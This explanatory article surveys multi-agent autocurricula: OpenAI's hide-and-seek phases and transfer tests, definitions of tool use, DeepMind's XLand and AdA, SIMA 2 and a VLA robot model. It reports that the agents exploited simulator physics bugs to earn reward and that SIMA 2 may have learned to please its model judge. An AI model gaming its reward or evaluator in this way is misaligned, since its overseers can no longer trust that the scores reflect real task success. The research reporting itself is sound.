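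An agent is a round body that can push itself across the floor and turn. It can also grab and lock objects, and each of these actions is an on/off switch. Grabbing attaches the agent to a nearby object for as long as the switch is on. Locking fixes an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

The simulator gives each agent the positions and velocities, rather than images, of the objects and players that are within its field of view and not behind a wall. A ring of distance sensors, similar to the laser scanners on self-driving cars, also measures how far the agent is from whatever surrounds it.

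At each step after the preparation period, the reward is

hiders' reward = +1 if every hider is out of sight, −1 if a seeker sees any of them

seekers' reward = −(hiders' reward)

Suppose the hiders stay out of sight for 100 of the remaining 144 steps and are visible for 44. Each hider finishes with 56 points and each seeker with −56. A well-hidden agent still loses points when a seeker spots its partner, so the hiders have a reason to protect each other. The only other term in the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so agents earn nothing for touching a box.

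OpenAI trained the agents by self-play, with the same reinforcement learning system it had used for Dota and for the robot hand. In the reported runs, all the agents shared one network, but each acted on its own observations and had its own memory. A second network, the value function, estimated future reward, and the algorithm used these estimates to determine whether an action had turned out better than expected. This second network was used only during training and received information about the whole arena, including whatever the walls hid from the agents.

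### How the players set each other problems

The researchers relied on competition, rather than explicit lessons on forts or ramps, to produce an autocurriculum. Leibo and colleagues, whose manifesto introduced the term six months earlier, explain the mechanism by separating a strategy from its implementation. Getting into the fort is a strategy, and to implement it a seeker needs a sequence of dozens of small pushes, turns and grabs. Most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into finding such sequences.

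When one side changes its strategy, different actions earn reward for the other side, a change that Leibo and colleagues call a challenge. Chasing works well against hiders that run but is almost useless against hiders behind a wall, so a seeker that follows its reward starts to learn something else. Reinforcement learning usually involves a trade-off between exploiting actions that already work and exploring ones that might work better. In an autocurriculum, agents explore because their old solutions stop working, which Leibo and colleagues call "exploration by exploitation". This helps with a common failure of trial-and-error learning, in which an agent settles on a mediocre solution because every small change to it gives a worse result.

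Challenges can also come from inside a group. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a shared pasture, where each herder gains by grazing more animals even though the pasture suffers. A community might respond by punishing overuse, but then it has to decide who will punish and who will monitor the punishers, so solving one problem creates another. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, every member of a team receives the same reward, so no agent can gain at its partners' expense, and all the new problems have to come from the opposing team.

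### Six phases

The agents went through six phases. Baker and colleagues give the timing of the first five, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the figure for the last.

| Phase | Games played so far | New behaviour | Pressure on the other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders flee | Hiders in the open are easy to see |
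| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | Seekers cannot see in or get in |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the fort, climb it and jump in | A fort no longer protects the hiders |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | Seekers have no ramp near the fort |
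| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the fort | Locking the ramps is no longer enough |
| Surf defence | About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they finish the fort | The agents found no answer |

In box surfing, a seeker rides a box across the arena to get over the wall of the fort. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, but seekers could still climb them. A seeker could bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp and step onto the box. The simulator let agents push themselves in any direction even when they were not touching the floor, so a seeker on top of a box could grab it, push, and move together with it.

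The gaps between phases vary widely. Ramp defence appeared only 10 million games after ramp use, probably because the hiders could already move and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps. Surfing took another 270 million games. It requires several actions in the right order, and a seeker that does only the first half gains nothing. OpenAI's researchers had assumed the sequence would end with ramp defence.

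The order of the phases is good evidence that competition produced them, because seekers have no use for ramps until hiders build forts, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps away until seekers climb them. The three independent training runs that Baker and colleagues plotted went through the same phases. They identified the phases by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many the agents locked. Reward alone would have been a poor guide because it can stay level while both teams improve.

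Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the forts and that none of the first four phases surprised them. They had, after all, put walls, movable boxes and climbable ramps in the arena. Only the surfing surprised them, though all six phases count as emergent behaviour.

Outside researchers disagreed about how much the result added. Wojciech Jaśkowski, of the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw no groundbreaking methods and asked whether anyone should be surprised after the successes in Dota and StarCraft. He is right about the methods, since the paper credits "standard reinforcement learning algorithms at scale". The novelty was the physical setting and the simple reward. Danny Lange, of the video game company Unity Technologies, was impressed by the tool use and by how quickly it appeared, although the first fort took 25 million games. He wondered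 whether such agents might one day invent a ladder.

### What the phases depended on

One condition was a large training batch. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the network after averaging over a batch of recent experience, which Baker and colleagues counted in chunks of ten consecutive steps. With their standard batch of 64,000 chunks, the agents reached ramp defence after about 34 hours of training. With 32,000, they needed a similar number of games but more time. With 8,000 or 16,000, they never reached it in the number of games the researchers allowed. They might have done so eventually, but shrinking the batch slowed learning more than proportionally. One plausible reason is that the first useful climb up a ramp is a rare accident, and in a small batch, noise from the other experience can obscure its effect.

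The randomness of the arenas also mattered. When Baker and colleagues reduced it, for instance by fixing the number or starting positions of the objects, fewer phases appeared. In some versions the hiders learned a cruder strategy, carrying boxes around as moving shields. Random layouts probably help agents discover new behaviour by chance. If a ramp happens to start next to a wall, a seeker can get over the wall by luck and learn from it, but in a fixed arena the ramp might never start there. Variation had a different effect on the robot hand, where it made a known behaviour more robust.

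Another condition was that the value function received information about the whole arena. Baker and colleagues compared it with a value function given only the agent's own observations, and found that at their scale the full information was critical to getting through the phases. This training method is legitimate and many researchers use it, but it means the agents learned with the help of information that no player of hide-and-seek has.

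The agents' tool use also depended on the rules. A fort keeps seekers out only because they cannot unlock the hiders' boxes. If they could, they could pull the wall apart and would have little reason to fetch a ramp. Hiders also need their head start, because without it they could hardly finish a fort before the seekers arrived. The penalty for leaving the play area was a correction. Without it, some hiders learned to take a box and run away with it forever, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site.

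The sequence depended on a fairly carefully designed game as well as on competition. This weakens the idea that an autocurriculum removes the need for people to design problems, which is the bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues hoped to escape. The OpenAI team still had to design an environment in which agents could learn all six lessons, although it did not have to design each lesson separately.

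### Competition compared with curiosity

Baker and colleagues tested whether any agent that explored the arena for long enough would learn to build with boxes, even without an opponent. They trained agents in the same simulator with intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for encountering something new instead of for winning.

The main version was count-based exploration. The algorithm counts how often the agent has visited each state of the environment and pays a bonus that shrinks with repetition. A common choice is

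bonus = 1 / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The first visit earns 1 point, the hundredth earns 0.1. The designer has to decide what counts as a state. In the simplest version, a state was just the positions of the boxes on the floor, so the agent could earn a bonus only by moving boxes to new places. In a fuller version, the state included everything that a hide-and-seek agent could observe. The researchers also tried a second method, random network distillation, which pays the agent for reaching situations that a separate network still predicts badly.

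The agents rewarded for reaching new states moved boxes around without apparent direction and did not build shelters. As the definition of a state came to include more information, they interacted with the boxes less. This is probably because when a state includes the agent's own position and speed, almost any movement produces a new state, so the agent can collect bonuses without touching a box. OpenAI concluded that competition would probably be the better way to produce skills relevant to people as environments become larger and more complex.

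The comparison shows that practice in this simulator is not enough to produce forts, but it is less convincing as evidence about curiosity in general. A shelter helps an agent hide but doesn't help it collect new box positions, so the experiment was bound to favour competition if the measure was how much the behaviour resembled building. The researchers also based their judgment that hide-and-seek behaviour was more "human-relevant" largely on watching it, and they tested only two kinds of novelty bonus. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of agent a task that neither had trained for, which the researchers did next.

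### Five tests outside the game

Baker and colleagues designed five small single-agent tasks that used the same boxes, ramps and actions as hide-and-seek. On each task, they compared an agent pretrained on hide-and-seek with one pretrained on count-based exploration and one with no pretraining.

Object counting tests whether an agent keeps track of things it can no longer see. The agent is fixed in one spot, watches six boxes slide left or right until they disappear behind a wall, and then has to report how many went each way. For this test the researchers left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory, much as the cube team had read the cube's size from the hand's memory. Hide-and-seek pretraining did slightly worse than count-based pretraining. This is a little surprising, because keeping track of opponents and boxes behind walls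 should help an agent at hide-and-seek. Count-based pretraining rewards new arrangements of objects, which may give an agent more reason to keep track of all of them.

In the lock and return task, an agent has to search six randomly arranged rooms for one box, lock it and go back to where it started. The hide-and-seek agent did slightly better than the other two agents. The task requires navigating and remembering a place, and hide-and-seek gives an agent plenty of practice at both.

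Sequential lock is a harder memory task. Four boxes stand in three rooms that have no doors but each contain a ramp. The boxes can be locked only in a particular order that the agent cannot see, so it has to try them, remember which ones it has dealt with, and use the ramps to move between rooms. The hide-and-seek agent again had a slight advantage, though one might have expected a large one because it had already learned to climb ramps during the game.

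In the construction from blueprint task, the agent has to put a box on each of one to four marked sites in an open room with eight boxes. Hide-and-seek pretraining helped slightly here too.

The fifth task, shelter construction, seems most similar to the game. The agent must use three long boxes and five cubes to build a shelter around a cylinder that does not move. Although the hide-and-seek agent had built shelters in millions of games, it learned slightly more slowly than a network trained from scratch and eventually did only as well.

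VITAlab's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (2019), a research group's digest of the paper, lists among its highlights that the strategies "transfer well to new problems". But it later reports, as OpenAI's own post did, that pretraining did not drastically improve performance or learning speed.

### Why so little carried over

Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning that the network had not stored fort building as a separate ability that further training could pick out and reuse. They distinguish skills from features, which are the network's internal descriptions of the scene, such as where the walls are and which boxes the agent has passed. They conjecture that pretraining helped on three tasks because the agents could reuse old features, and that doing better on the other two would have required reusing skills, which is harder.

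The researchers also saved copies of the policy from each of the six phases and fine-tuned them on the same tests. Copies from later phases did better on the two tasks that involve navigation and memory, but not on the two construction tasks. A copy from the running-and-chasing phase, before the agents had used any tools, did about as well at construction as copies that had built forts for hundreds of millions of games. The later copies should have done better if fort building had given the agents a reusable skill. The small benefit on the blueprint task therefore had little to do with tool use, and probably came from something more basic, such as knowing how to move around.

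The test method may be part of the explanation. Before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the final layer of the policy network with a fresh one. That layer turns the network's internal description of the scene into actions. The description can remain intact after the replacement, but a practised sequence of movements probably cannot, so the method made features easier to reuse than skills. The pretrained agent may also have had habits to unlearn. In the game, a good fort surrounds the builder and blocks a seeker's view, while in the test the builder can stand outside and there is no seeker. Both possibilities are compatible with the idea of entangled skills, but they make it harder to tell how much the agents had learned about building.

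The researchers repeated each test from only three random starting points, or six for the blueprint task because its results varied more. With so few runs, a slight advantage or disadvantage could easily be luck, so the order in which the three kinds of agent finished is weak evidence of any real difference between them. A large benefit would have been visible even with three runs, but none appeared.

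The tests otherwise strongly favoured transfer, because the agent kept the same body, actions, kinds of object and simulated physics. On the ladder of transfer in the first section, only the task changed. A household robot would also face new objects, rooms and instructions. The tests did not count the earlier training, which took hundreds of millions of games. By Narvekar and colleagues' standard of strong transfer, which includes that training, hide-and-seek would have been an extremely inefficient way to learn to put boxes on marks.

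### Whether it counts as tool use

Most people would say that a seeker uses a tool when it fetches a ramp to climb a wall. Researchers who study animals have argued about similar cases for decades. *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the most influential definition, by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck. It requires an animal to use a loose or at least movable external object to change the form, position or condition of something else or of the animal itself. The animal must also hold and manipulate the object during or before use, and be responsible for orienting it properly.

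Ramp use meets this definition because the seeker grabs a loose object, places it against the fort at a suitable angle and uses it to change its own position. Fort building is less clear, since the hiders are making a structure. Hurwitz, Almeida-Warren and colleagues (2026) note in *Impacted Bones*, a review of tool use in primates and early humans, that researchers still disagree about whether building a nest counts. The two defensive phases do not really qualify, since a hider that locks a ramp in a corner is keeping a tool from its opponents without using one itself.

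Narrower definitions exclude even the ramp. Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023) explain in the survey *Robot tool use* that St. Amant and Horton required the tool to interact dynamically with its target. Under that rule, an ape that stacks boxes to reach bananas is not using a tool, because the boxes stay still once stacked. A ramp leaning on a wall is much the same. St. Amant and Horton also count objects that control the flow of information between an animal and others. A fort that blocks the seekers' view might qualify, so their definition could, oddly, include the forts but not the ramps.

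Colbourne and colleagues prefer the term "tooling", which means grasping an object and, while still holding it, controlling the contact between that object and a target. Probing a termite nest with a stick counts as tooling, but propping something up and climbing it does not. In a large catalogue of animal tool use, they found that only 81 of 201 kinds of behaviour met this standard. They prefer this concept because a held tool changes how the body works, since the animal has to control the tip of the stick instead of its fingers. The hide-and-seek agents did not face this problem, because they had no fingers and the grab switch attached the object for them.

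Qin and colleagues list three abilities that a robot needs to use tools: perceiving the tool and its target, physically handling the tool, and reasoning about what to do with it. In hide-and-seek, the simulator supplied almost all of the perception by giving the agents exact positions, and most of the handling through the grab and lock switches. The agents still had to push a ramp into place, but they could not fumble it or misjudge its weight in the hand. The robot hand did the difficult handling itself, but a conventional program made the decisions. However tool use is defined, neither project combined the agents' decision-making with the hand's physical skill, so it would be wrong to credit both strengths to a single system.

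Quanta Magazine also reports that Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, thought the agents had not only learned to win but had taught themselves to make their own tools. Shumaker and colleagues define tool manufacture as structurally modifying an object so that it works, or works better, as a tool. The agents moved and locked objects that the designers had provided, but never modified any of them. The closest they came to tool manufacture was perhaps building a fort from several boxes.

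Researchers also disagree about whether tool use implies understanding. *Response*, a reply in a dispute over whether dogs that chew sticks are using tools, argues that tool use is a kind of behaviour that very different mental processes can produce. It cites Beck, who left mental processes out of his definition. Qin and colleagues instead read Beck as holding that an animal should understand the connection between the tool and the goal, because otherwise a rat that presses a lever for food would be a tool user. For robots, they require purposeful manipulation and exclude goals reached by random exploration.

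On the behavioural view, what the agents did is enough to count as tool use. The other view also requires evidence of understanding, which researchers can look for in new situations. Biologists distinguish flexible tool use from the stereotyped kind, in which a species uses one tool in one way for one purpose. Antlions, insects that throw sand at their prey, are a standard example of stereotyped use. A chimpanzee that adjusts its stick to each termite nest is more flexible. The hide-and-seek agents coped with new arenas in every game, so they were more adaptable than an antlion. But their experience gave them no advantage when the purpose changed from hiding themselves to sheltering a cylinder.

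Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, drew the same distinction in comments to Quanta Magazine, asking whether such work aims to imitate how evolution fits a creature to one niche or how people and other higher animals solve unfamiliar problems. The transfer results suggest that hide-and-seek did the former. Bowen Baker himself told the magazine that the agents were very far from anything he would consider intelligent.

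### Flaws in the simulator

Box surfing relied on a shortcut in the simulator, since a real person standing on a crate cannot move it by pulling at it. Other tricks exploited the physics more directly. According to OpenAI's list, as relayed by Packt Hub, hiders pushed ramps out of the arena by abusing the way the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, so that the simulator launched them into the air.

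These discoveries show how thoroughly reinforcement learning searches. Without being told that loopholes existed, the agents found combinations of actions that the designers had not considered. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes for original solutions, but training reinforces exploiting an error in the program just as it reinforces a clever use of a box, because both earn the same reward. Baker and colleagues list preventing such unwanted behaviour as a problem for future research.

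The simulator's flaws also affect how to count the phases. Surfing works only because the simulator lets agents push while they are off the ground, and surf defence is only a response to surfing. Without that shortcut, the sequence might well have ended at ramp defence, after four phases and about 110 million games. More than three quarters of the training time went into discovering and countering a move that would not work in the real world.

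Depending on the simulator's errors would be a serious problem for a robot. Baker and colleagues had no physical robot and, unlike the cube team, mainly varied the layout of the arena, so nothing discouraged their agents from doing so. Quanta Magazine claimed in a subtitle that the strategies "could transfer to the real world", but Baker and colleagues did not test this.

### The end of the sequence

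After surf defence, the agents stopped producing new strategies. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the space of strategies in their arena is "inherently bounded" and probably contains nothing beyond the six phases. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, but also suggest that self-play in a sufficiently complex environment could lead to open-ended growth. The experiment works well as a proof of concept, but it gives less support to the suggestion of open-ended growth, because new strategies stopped appearing and the later ones took far longer to emerge than the earlier ones.

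Leibo and colleagues had already asked whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to replace human designers, and answered "Perhaps not". Other animals have competed for as long as our ancestors did without accumulating technology, so competition alone cannot explain human inventiveness. Leibo and colleagues think the missing ingredient is culture, which preserves inventions and lets later generations build on them. A larger population produces more inventions and is less likely to lose them, and the inventions in turn support a larger population. Hide-and-seek has no equivalent process. The agents could use what they had learned about boxes to counter ramps, but they could not add a new kind of object to the arena or change the rules.

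OpenAI's researchers proposed making agents use their skills in more varied contexts, which they expected would make those skills more general. They released the environment and the five tests so that others could measure progress. Baker also suggested adding many more players. DeepMind pursued variety on a much larger scale in a simulated world called XLand, where hide-and-seek was one of the games that agents had to play without having trained on it.

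## Agents trained across many simulated worlds

In XLand, software generates both the 3D arenas and the rules of the games, so agents practise on far more varied tasks than in hide-and-seek. DeepMind (2021) presented the project as a way to move beyond agents that learn one game at a time.

### A generator of games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an XLand task as a world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players.

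The generator builds each world by laying connecting floor tiles and ramps on a grid, then scattering movable objects in four shapes and three colours. Even a nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ usable layouts. Each player sees a camera image from its own position, whereas the hide-and-seek agents received exact coordinates. Each player also carries one of two gadgets, either one that freezes an object in place for five seconds or one that removes an object or a player for three seconds.

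Goals are combinations of simple conditions, such as being near, holding or seeing something, and their opposites. Conditions joined by "and" form an option, and a goal has one or more options joined by "or". A player might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else keep an opponent in view. If a true condition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, then

reward at each step = max over options of (min over the conditions in that option)

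so the player earns a point whenever at least one option is completely true. A game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, which makes 900 the highest possible score. Hide-and-seek needs only one condition per player: the seeker must see the opponent, and the hider must not be seen.

About 200 conditions can be combined into more than 10³⁷ different two-player games when each goal has three options with three conditions each. That number overstates the variety, since it counts two games as different even if one only swaps purple for yellow and poses nearly the same problem.

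The co-players include one that does nothing, one that acts at random and the best agents from earlier rounds of training. Depending on the players' goals, a co-player can be a rival, a partner or irrelevant. The agent sees its own goal but not its co-players'.

### Choosing what to practise

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything. Suppose a task has only two outcomes and the agent succeeds with probability p. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds and largest when it succeeds half the time. Reinforcement learning works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it has little to work with when all attempts end alike. DeepMind automated the search for tasks between these extremes:

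1. The generator proposes a world, a game and co-players.
2. The agent plays the task ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random.
3. The program keeps the task if the agent rarely gets a high score, the agent reliably beats the control policy, and the control policy does badly.
4. The agent trains on the tasks that passed. The program then tests new proposals against the improved agent, so tasks that were once too hard can pass and tasks that have become easy drop out.

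In an example from Stooke and colleagues, the program might reject a task if the agent scored above 450 in any of the ten games, or if it failed to beat the control policy by 2 points in all of them. The researchers did not fix these thresholds. They trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and regularly replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones.

Training ran for five generations, and each one after the first began by imitating the previous generation's best agent. In the first two generations, the agent earned reward for achieving its goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged it to keep changing its surroundings.

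In an experiment on the later stage of training, removing task selection cut the agents' tenth-percentile score, the score that an agent exceeds on 90% of tasks, by about 65%. Replacing the parallel population with separate runs cut the score by about 20%, and simplifying the network as well cut it by roughly another 30%.

These experiments do not separate the effects of competition from those of task diversity, because no run removed the opponents or shrank the collection of games while keeping everything else the same. The effects also became harder to separate during training. As the agents improved, the selection program increasingly picked competitive games against strong opponents, although nobody had programmed it to favor them.

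### Unseen games and half an hour of practice

The main test consisted of 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The final agent scored on 95% of them, though a single point out of 900 was enough to count as scoring. Stooke and colleagues found that the remaining tasks were impossible even for a person. Most of the impossible tasks required the player to make an opponent hold something or stand somewhere. A stricter measure compared the agent's score on each game with that of the best mixture of previously trained agents. The agent's median score was 112% of the mixture's, and its tenth percentile was 82%. These figures measure progress over earlier agents, but not how close the agent came to the best possible play.

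The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including hide-and-seek. As a hider, the agent ran from the seeker, often up a ramp and around to the far side of a platform. As a seeker, it followed its opponent closely. OpenAI's agents similarly began by running and chasing, before they learned to use boxes. The agent had trained on the goal of seeing the other player, but never against an opponent whose goal was to stay hidden.

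In one hand-designed world, an object sat on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation the training generator never produced. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues call this tool use but acknowledge that the throwing may have been a general habit of disturbing things when stuck. The agent failed at tasks that needed several ramps.

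Fine-tuning gave stronger evidence of transfer. The researchers trained the agent for another 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, on each of a selection of the hand-designed tasks. They compared it with an agent that had the same amount of practice but no earlier training.

| Agent | Average share of the 900-point maximum |
|---|---|
| From scratch, after 30 minutes | 9% |
| Pretrained in XLand, no practice on the task | 39% |
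| Pretrained in XLand, after 30 minutes | 77% |

Hide-and-seek pretraining had given, at best, a slight advantage on its five transfer tests. Here the advantage was large, and it extended to a task that the pretrained agent had failed completely before fine-tuning. In that task, a co-player followed the agent, which had to lead it onto a particular floor. But the agent trained from scratch earned no reward on most tasks, so the comparison partly reflects how rarely random movement produces a first reward. The pretraining was also long, with single runs in the experiments on task selection lasting 16 to 20 billion steps, at least 160 times as long as the fine-tuning.

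### Learning a game's rules within a few attempts

In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team presented AdA, an agent that gets better at an unfamiliar game over a few attempts without fine-tuning its network's weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes how the team extended XLand with rules that transform objects. When a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for example, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The new version has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In some, the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects combine, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs.

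During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every attempt, but the agent kept its memory, so it could use the first attempt to find out how the objects behaved and apply that knowledge in the next. Training adjusted the weights to make the agent good at this kind of learning, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. OpenAI's cube policy also adapted through its memory, but only to things like the size of the cube or a broken joint. AdA had to work out the rules of a game, which is closer to acquiring a new skill in Chollet's sense, though all the games belonged to one family.

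AdA improved within minutes on difficult tasks it had not seen before, and in a study, human players who had been given training adapted on a similar timescale.

The team credits a huge and varied set of tasks, a large memory and a curriculum of tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, and it varied each of these in separate experiments. An ordinary recurrent network, the same general kind of memory that the cube policy had, could not adapt on these tasks. Two designs that use attention, which lets a network look back at particular stored moments, did much better.

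The team tried two ways of choosing tasks for the curriculum, and each strongly improved performance. One was a filter like XLand's, using a control policy that takes no actions. The other kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. A new task entered the archive only if it replaced one with lower regret. The team measured regret on the agent's last attempt at a task, to favour tasks that were still hard for the agent after practice.

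Adaptation also depended on the size and complexity of the task collection. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* therefore gives more direct evidence that task diversity and memory matter than the first XLand project. Some tasks involved other players, but competition is not one of the three ingredients. An agent can apparently become adaptable without escalating competition, if it keeps getting suitable problems from another source.

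### When competition and variety interact

In a competitive game, the contributions of competition and variety may not be separable. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses opponents and arenas together. It keeps a population of past opponents and, for each one, a list of the arenas in which the learning agent has high regret. In a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, Samvelyan estimated regret for 16 arenas against every opponent. The most difficult pair was not the opponent and the arena that were hardest on average. An opponent that is easy to beat on an open field might be hard to beat among walls, so the value of a new opponent depends on the arena.

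Competition can also produce reusable skills within a single game if designers keep those skills separate. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained simulated robots to wrestle, fence, box and play air hockey by self-play. One part of the policy picks from five or six numbered skills every ten steps. Another turns the chosen skill into movement, and it receives information about the robot's own body but none about the opponent. Its reward is

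game reward + λ log q(z | s)

where z is the chosen skill, s is the state of the body, q is the probability that a separate network assigns to the right skill after observing the body, and λ sets the weight of this term. The policy earns more when its skills are easy to tell apart.

After training, Rho and colleagues had people choose the robot's skills by pressing buttons. Without training the robot further, people could steer it through a maze or use it to push a cube, neither of which had been part of the game. This fits the explanation that the hide-and-seek agents' skills were too entangled to reuse. But people decided which skill each new task needed, much as a conventional solver planned the moves for OpenAI's Rubik's Cube robot. The experiment therefore shows that the movements were reusable, not that the agent could choose the right ones itself.

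### Adding knowledge from language

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that is a version of Gemini, Google's general language model. It therefore starts with a great deal of knowledge about the world outside its training environments, which the XLand agents lacked. It receives the game as video and sends keyboard and mouse commands. The team fine-tuned a small Gemini model mainly on recordings of people playing, plus synthetic examples of dialogue and reasoning, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. The training covered three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*.

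In these familiar environments, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its 2024 predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to that of experienced human players under the same time limits. The human players did better without the limits, since some tasks allowed only three seconds and people lost time to slow connections and inattention. SIMA 2 remained weaker at combat and at gathering resources.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in two games absent from its gameplay training. In *ASKA*, a Viking survival game, and on a set of *Minecraft* tasks, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's. It had some success on 26 of the 50 kinds of *Minecraft* task, compared with two for SIMA 1. People new to the games succeeded on about 32% of a sample of *ASKA* tasks and 19% of a sample of *Minecraft* tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's first attempts are approaching those of a human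 newcomer.

The human figures include only first attempts, because people learned how the game worked within two or three tasks and no longer counted as newcomers. This makes the comparison of first attempts fair, but it leaves out the rapid learning that Chollet considers the core of intelligence and that AdA was built to reproduce.

Some of SIMA 2's abilities must come from language pretraining. It follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay data were in English. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it heads for the red one. *Minecraft* is widely discussed online, so Gemini's pretraining data probably included a lot about the game. *ASKA* is a better test in this respect because it only came out in 2024.

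Language pretraining was not enough by itself. Without gameplay training, the small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after the team had worked on their prompts. Gameplay training was therefore necessary, at least for the models of 2025, but the team did not run the opposite test of training a network without language pretraining on the same recordings. SIMA 1 comes closest, since it learned its language from the gameplay annotations, but its training data and methods also differed. The team also did not report how performance on unseen games changed with the number of training games. Competition between agents played no part in the generality, which probably came from language knowledge and human recordings together, in unknown proportions.

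Learning to play also weakened some of the model's other abilities. The fully trained model scored 8% lower than the original on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions. *SIMA 2* calls these losses modest, but the drop on the science questions seems larger than that.

### Language models that set the tasks

XLand's program could check whether a player had met its goal because it had access to the simulator's exact state. Commercial games rarely provide this access, so the SIMA Team also used two Gemini models. One proposes an achievable task based on the current scene, and after SIMA 2 attempts it, the other scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts.

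To isolate the effect of the judge, the team first used a fixed list of *ASKA* tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. Over successive rounds, SIMA 2's scores rose above 50, the threshold for success, across the whole list, and on some tasks they exceeded the scores of human recordings. But the team used the judge's scores both to train SIMA 2 and to measure its improvement, so the agent might partly have learned to do whatever the judge rewards, as the hide-and-seek agents learned to exploit their simulator. The team had adjusted the judge's instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

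Models given video of an agent's play can also detect progress that a score misses. An agent that succeeds at a task 5% of the time will fail all of ten trial games about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and a selection program that requires a success would then reject the task. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) gives an example from the strategy game *StarCraft*. A team of agents had won no battles, but a video showed it gaining a clear advantage in numbers and then losing to the last enemy. A small video-language model recommended more practice on the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

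In experiments, this method produced better training sequences than methods that use only numerical scores. It also did better than a version of itself without the videos, which is good evidence that the videos help. Every task was a *StarCraft* battle, so the experiments don't show how widely the resulting skills apply. The model also chose battles from a fixed list, with a separate program matching each of its answers to the nearest valid battle, so it could order the battles but not create new ones.

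Pantè and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system, OMNI-EPIC, which requires environments that a program can rewrite in code. Its developers tried using video models to judge success and found them too unreliable. Newer models may be better, but any system that relies on a model's judgments, as SIMA 2's self-training does, inherits the model's mistakes.

### The same controls everywhere

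All these tests of generality kept much of the environment the same. Stooke and colleagues made sure that no training task duplicated a test task, but the same generator produced both, with the same objects, physics and ways of moving. Even the hand-designed tasks used XLand's building blocks. The agent also seems to have relied on regularities in the generator. Training worlds never contained a pit without a way out, and when a hand-designed task put such a pit between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and stayed there instead of building a ramp across.

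SIMA 2 faced a harder test in *ASKA* and *Minecraft*, which other companies had designed with their own graphics, menus and rules, though both games involve gathering, crafting and fighting, as several of the training games do. The team moved further from the training games with *The Gunk*, a story-driven game in which the player cleans a planet with a suction device, and with photorealistic scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk* while a person gave it instructions, and it could navigate to landmarks in the generated scenes. The team reported examples from these trials but no success rates.

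SIMA 2 used a keyboard and mouse in every game. The team suggests that such an agent might eventually control a physical robot in the same way, but has not tested this. A game handles the physical details of an action once the player presses the right key, so picking up a log takes no more skill than picking up a berry. But a robot has to find a grip that suits each object, and the movements needed depend on its arm and hand.

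## Robot models trained on many tasks and many machines

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are meant to combine a pretrained model's knowledge of images and language with the physical skill that robots, unlike game characters, need. A single VLA can carry out many tasks and control several kinds of robot, whereas OpenAI's robot hand needed a new policy for each task.

A detailed recent example is π0.7, a model that the US start-up Physical Intelligence presented in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works and reports tests in unfamiliar rooms, on unfamiliar instructions and tasks, and on robots that had never done the task. The company designed, ran and scored these tests itself.

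### How a VLA produces a movement

π0.7 turns an instruction into movement in four steps:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each of the robot's wrists, along with frames from the last few seconds and the positions of the joints.
2. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction. π0.7 uses Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Gemma had already learned to connect pictures with text, so it does not have to learn from robot recordings what a fridge looks like.
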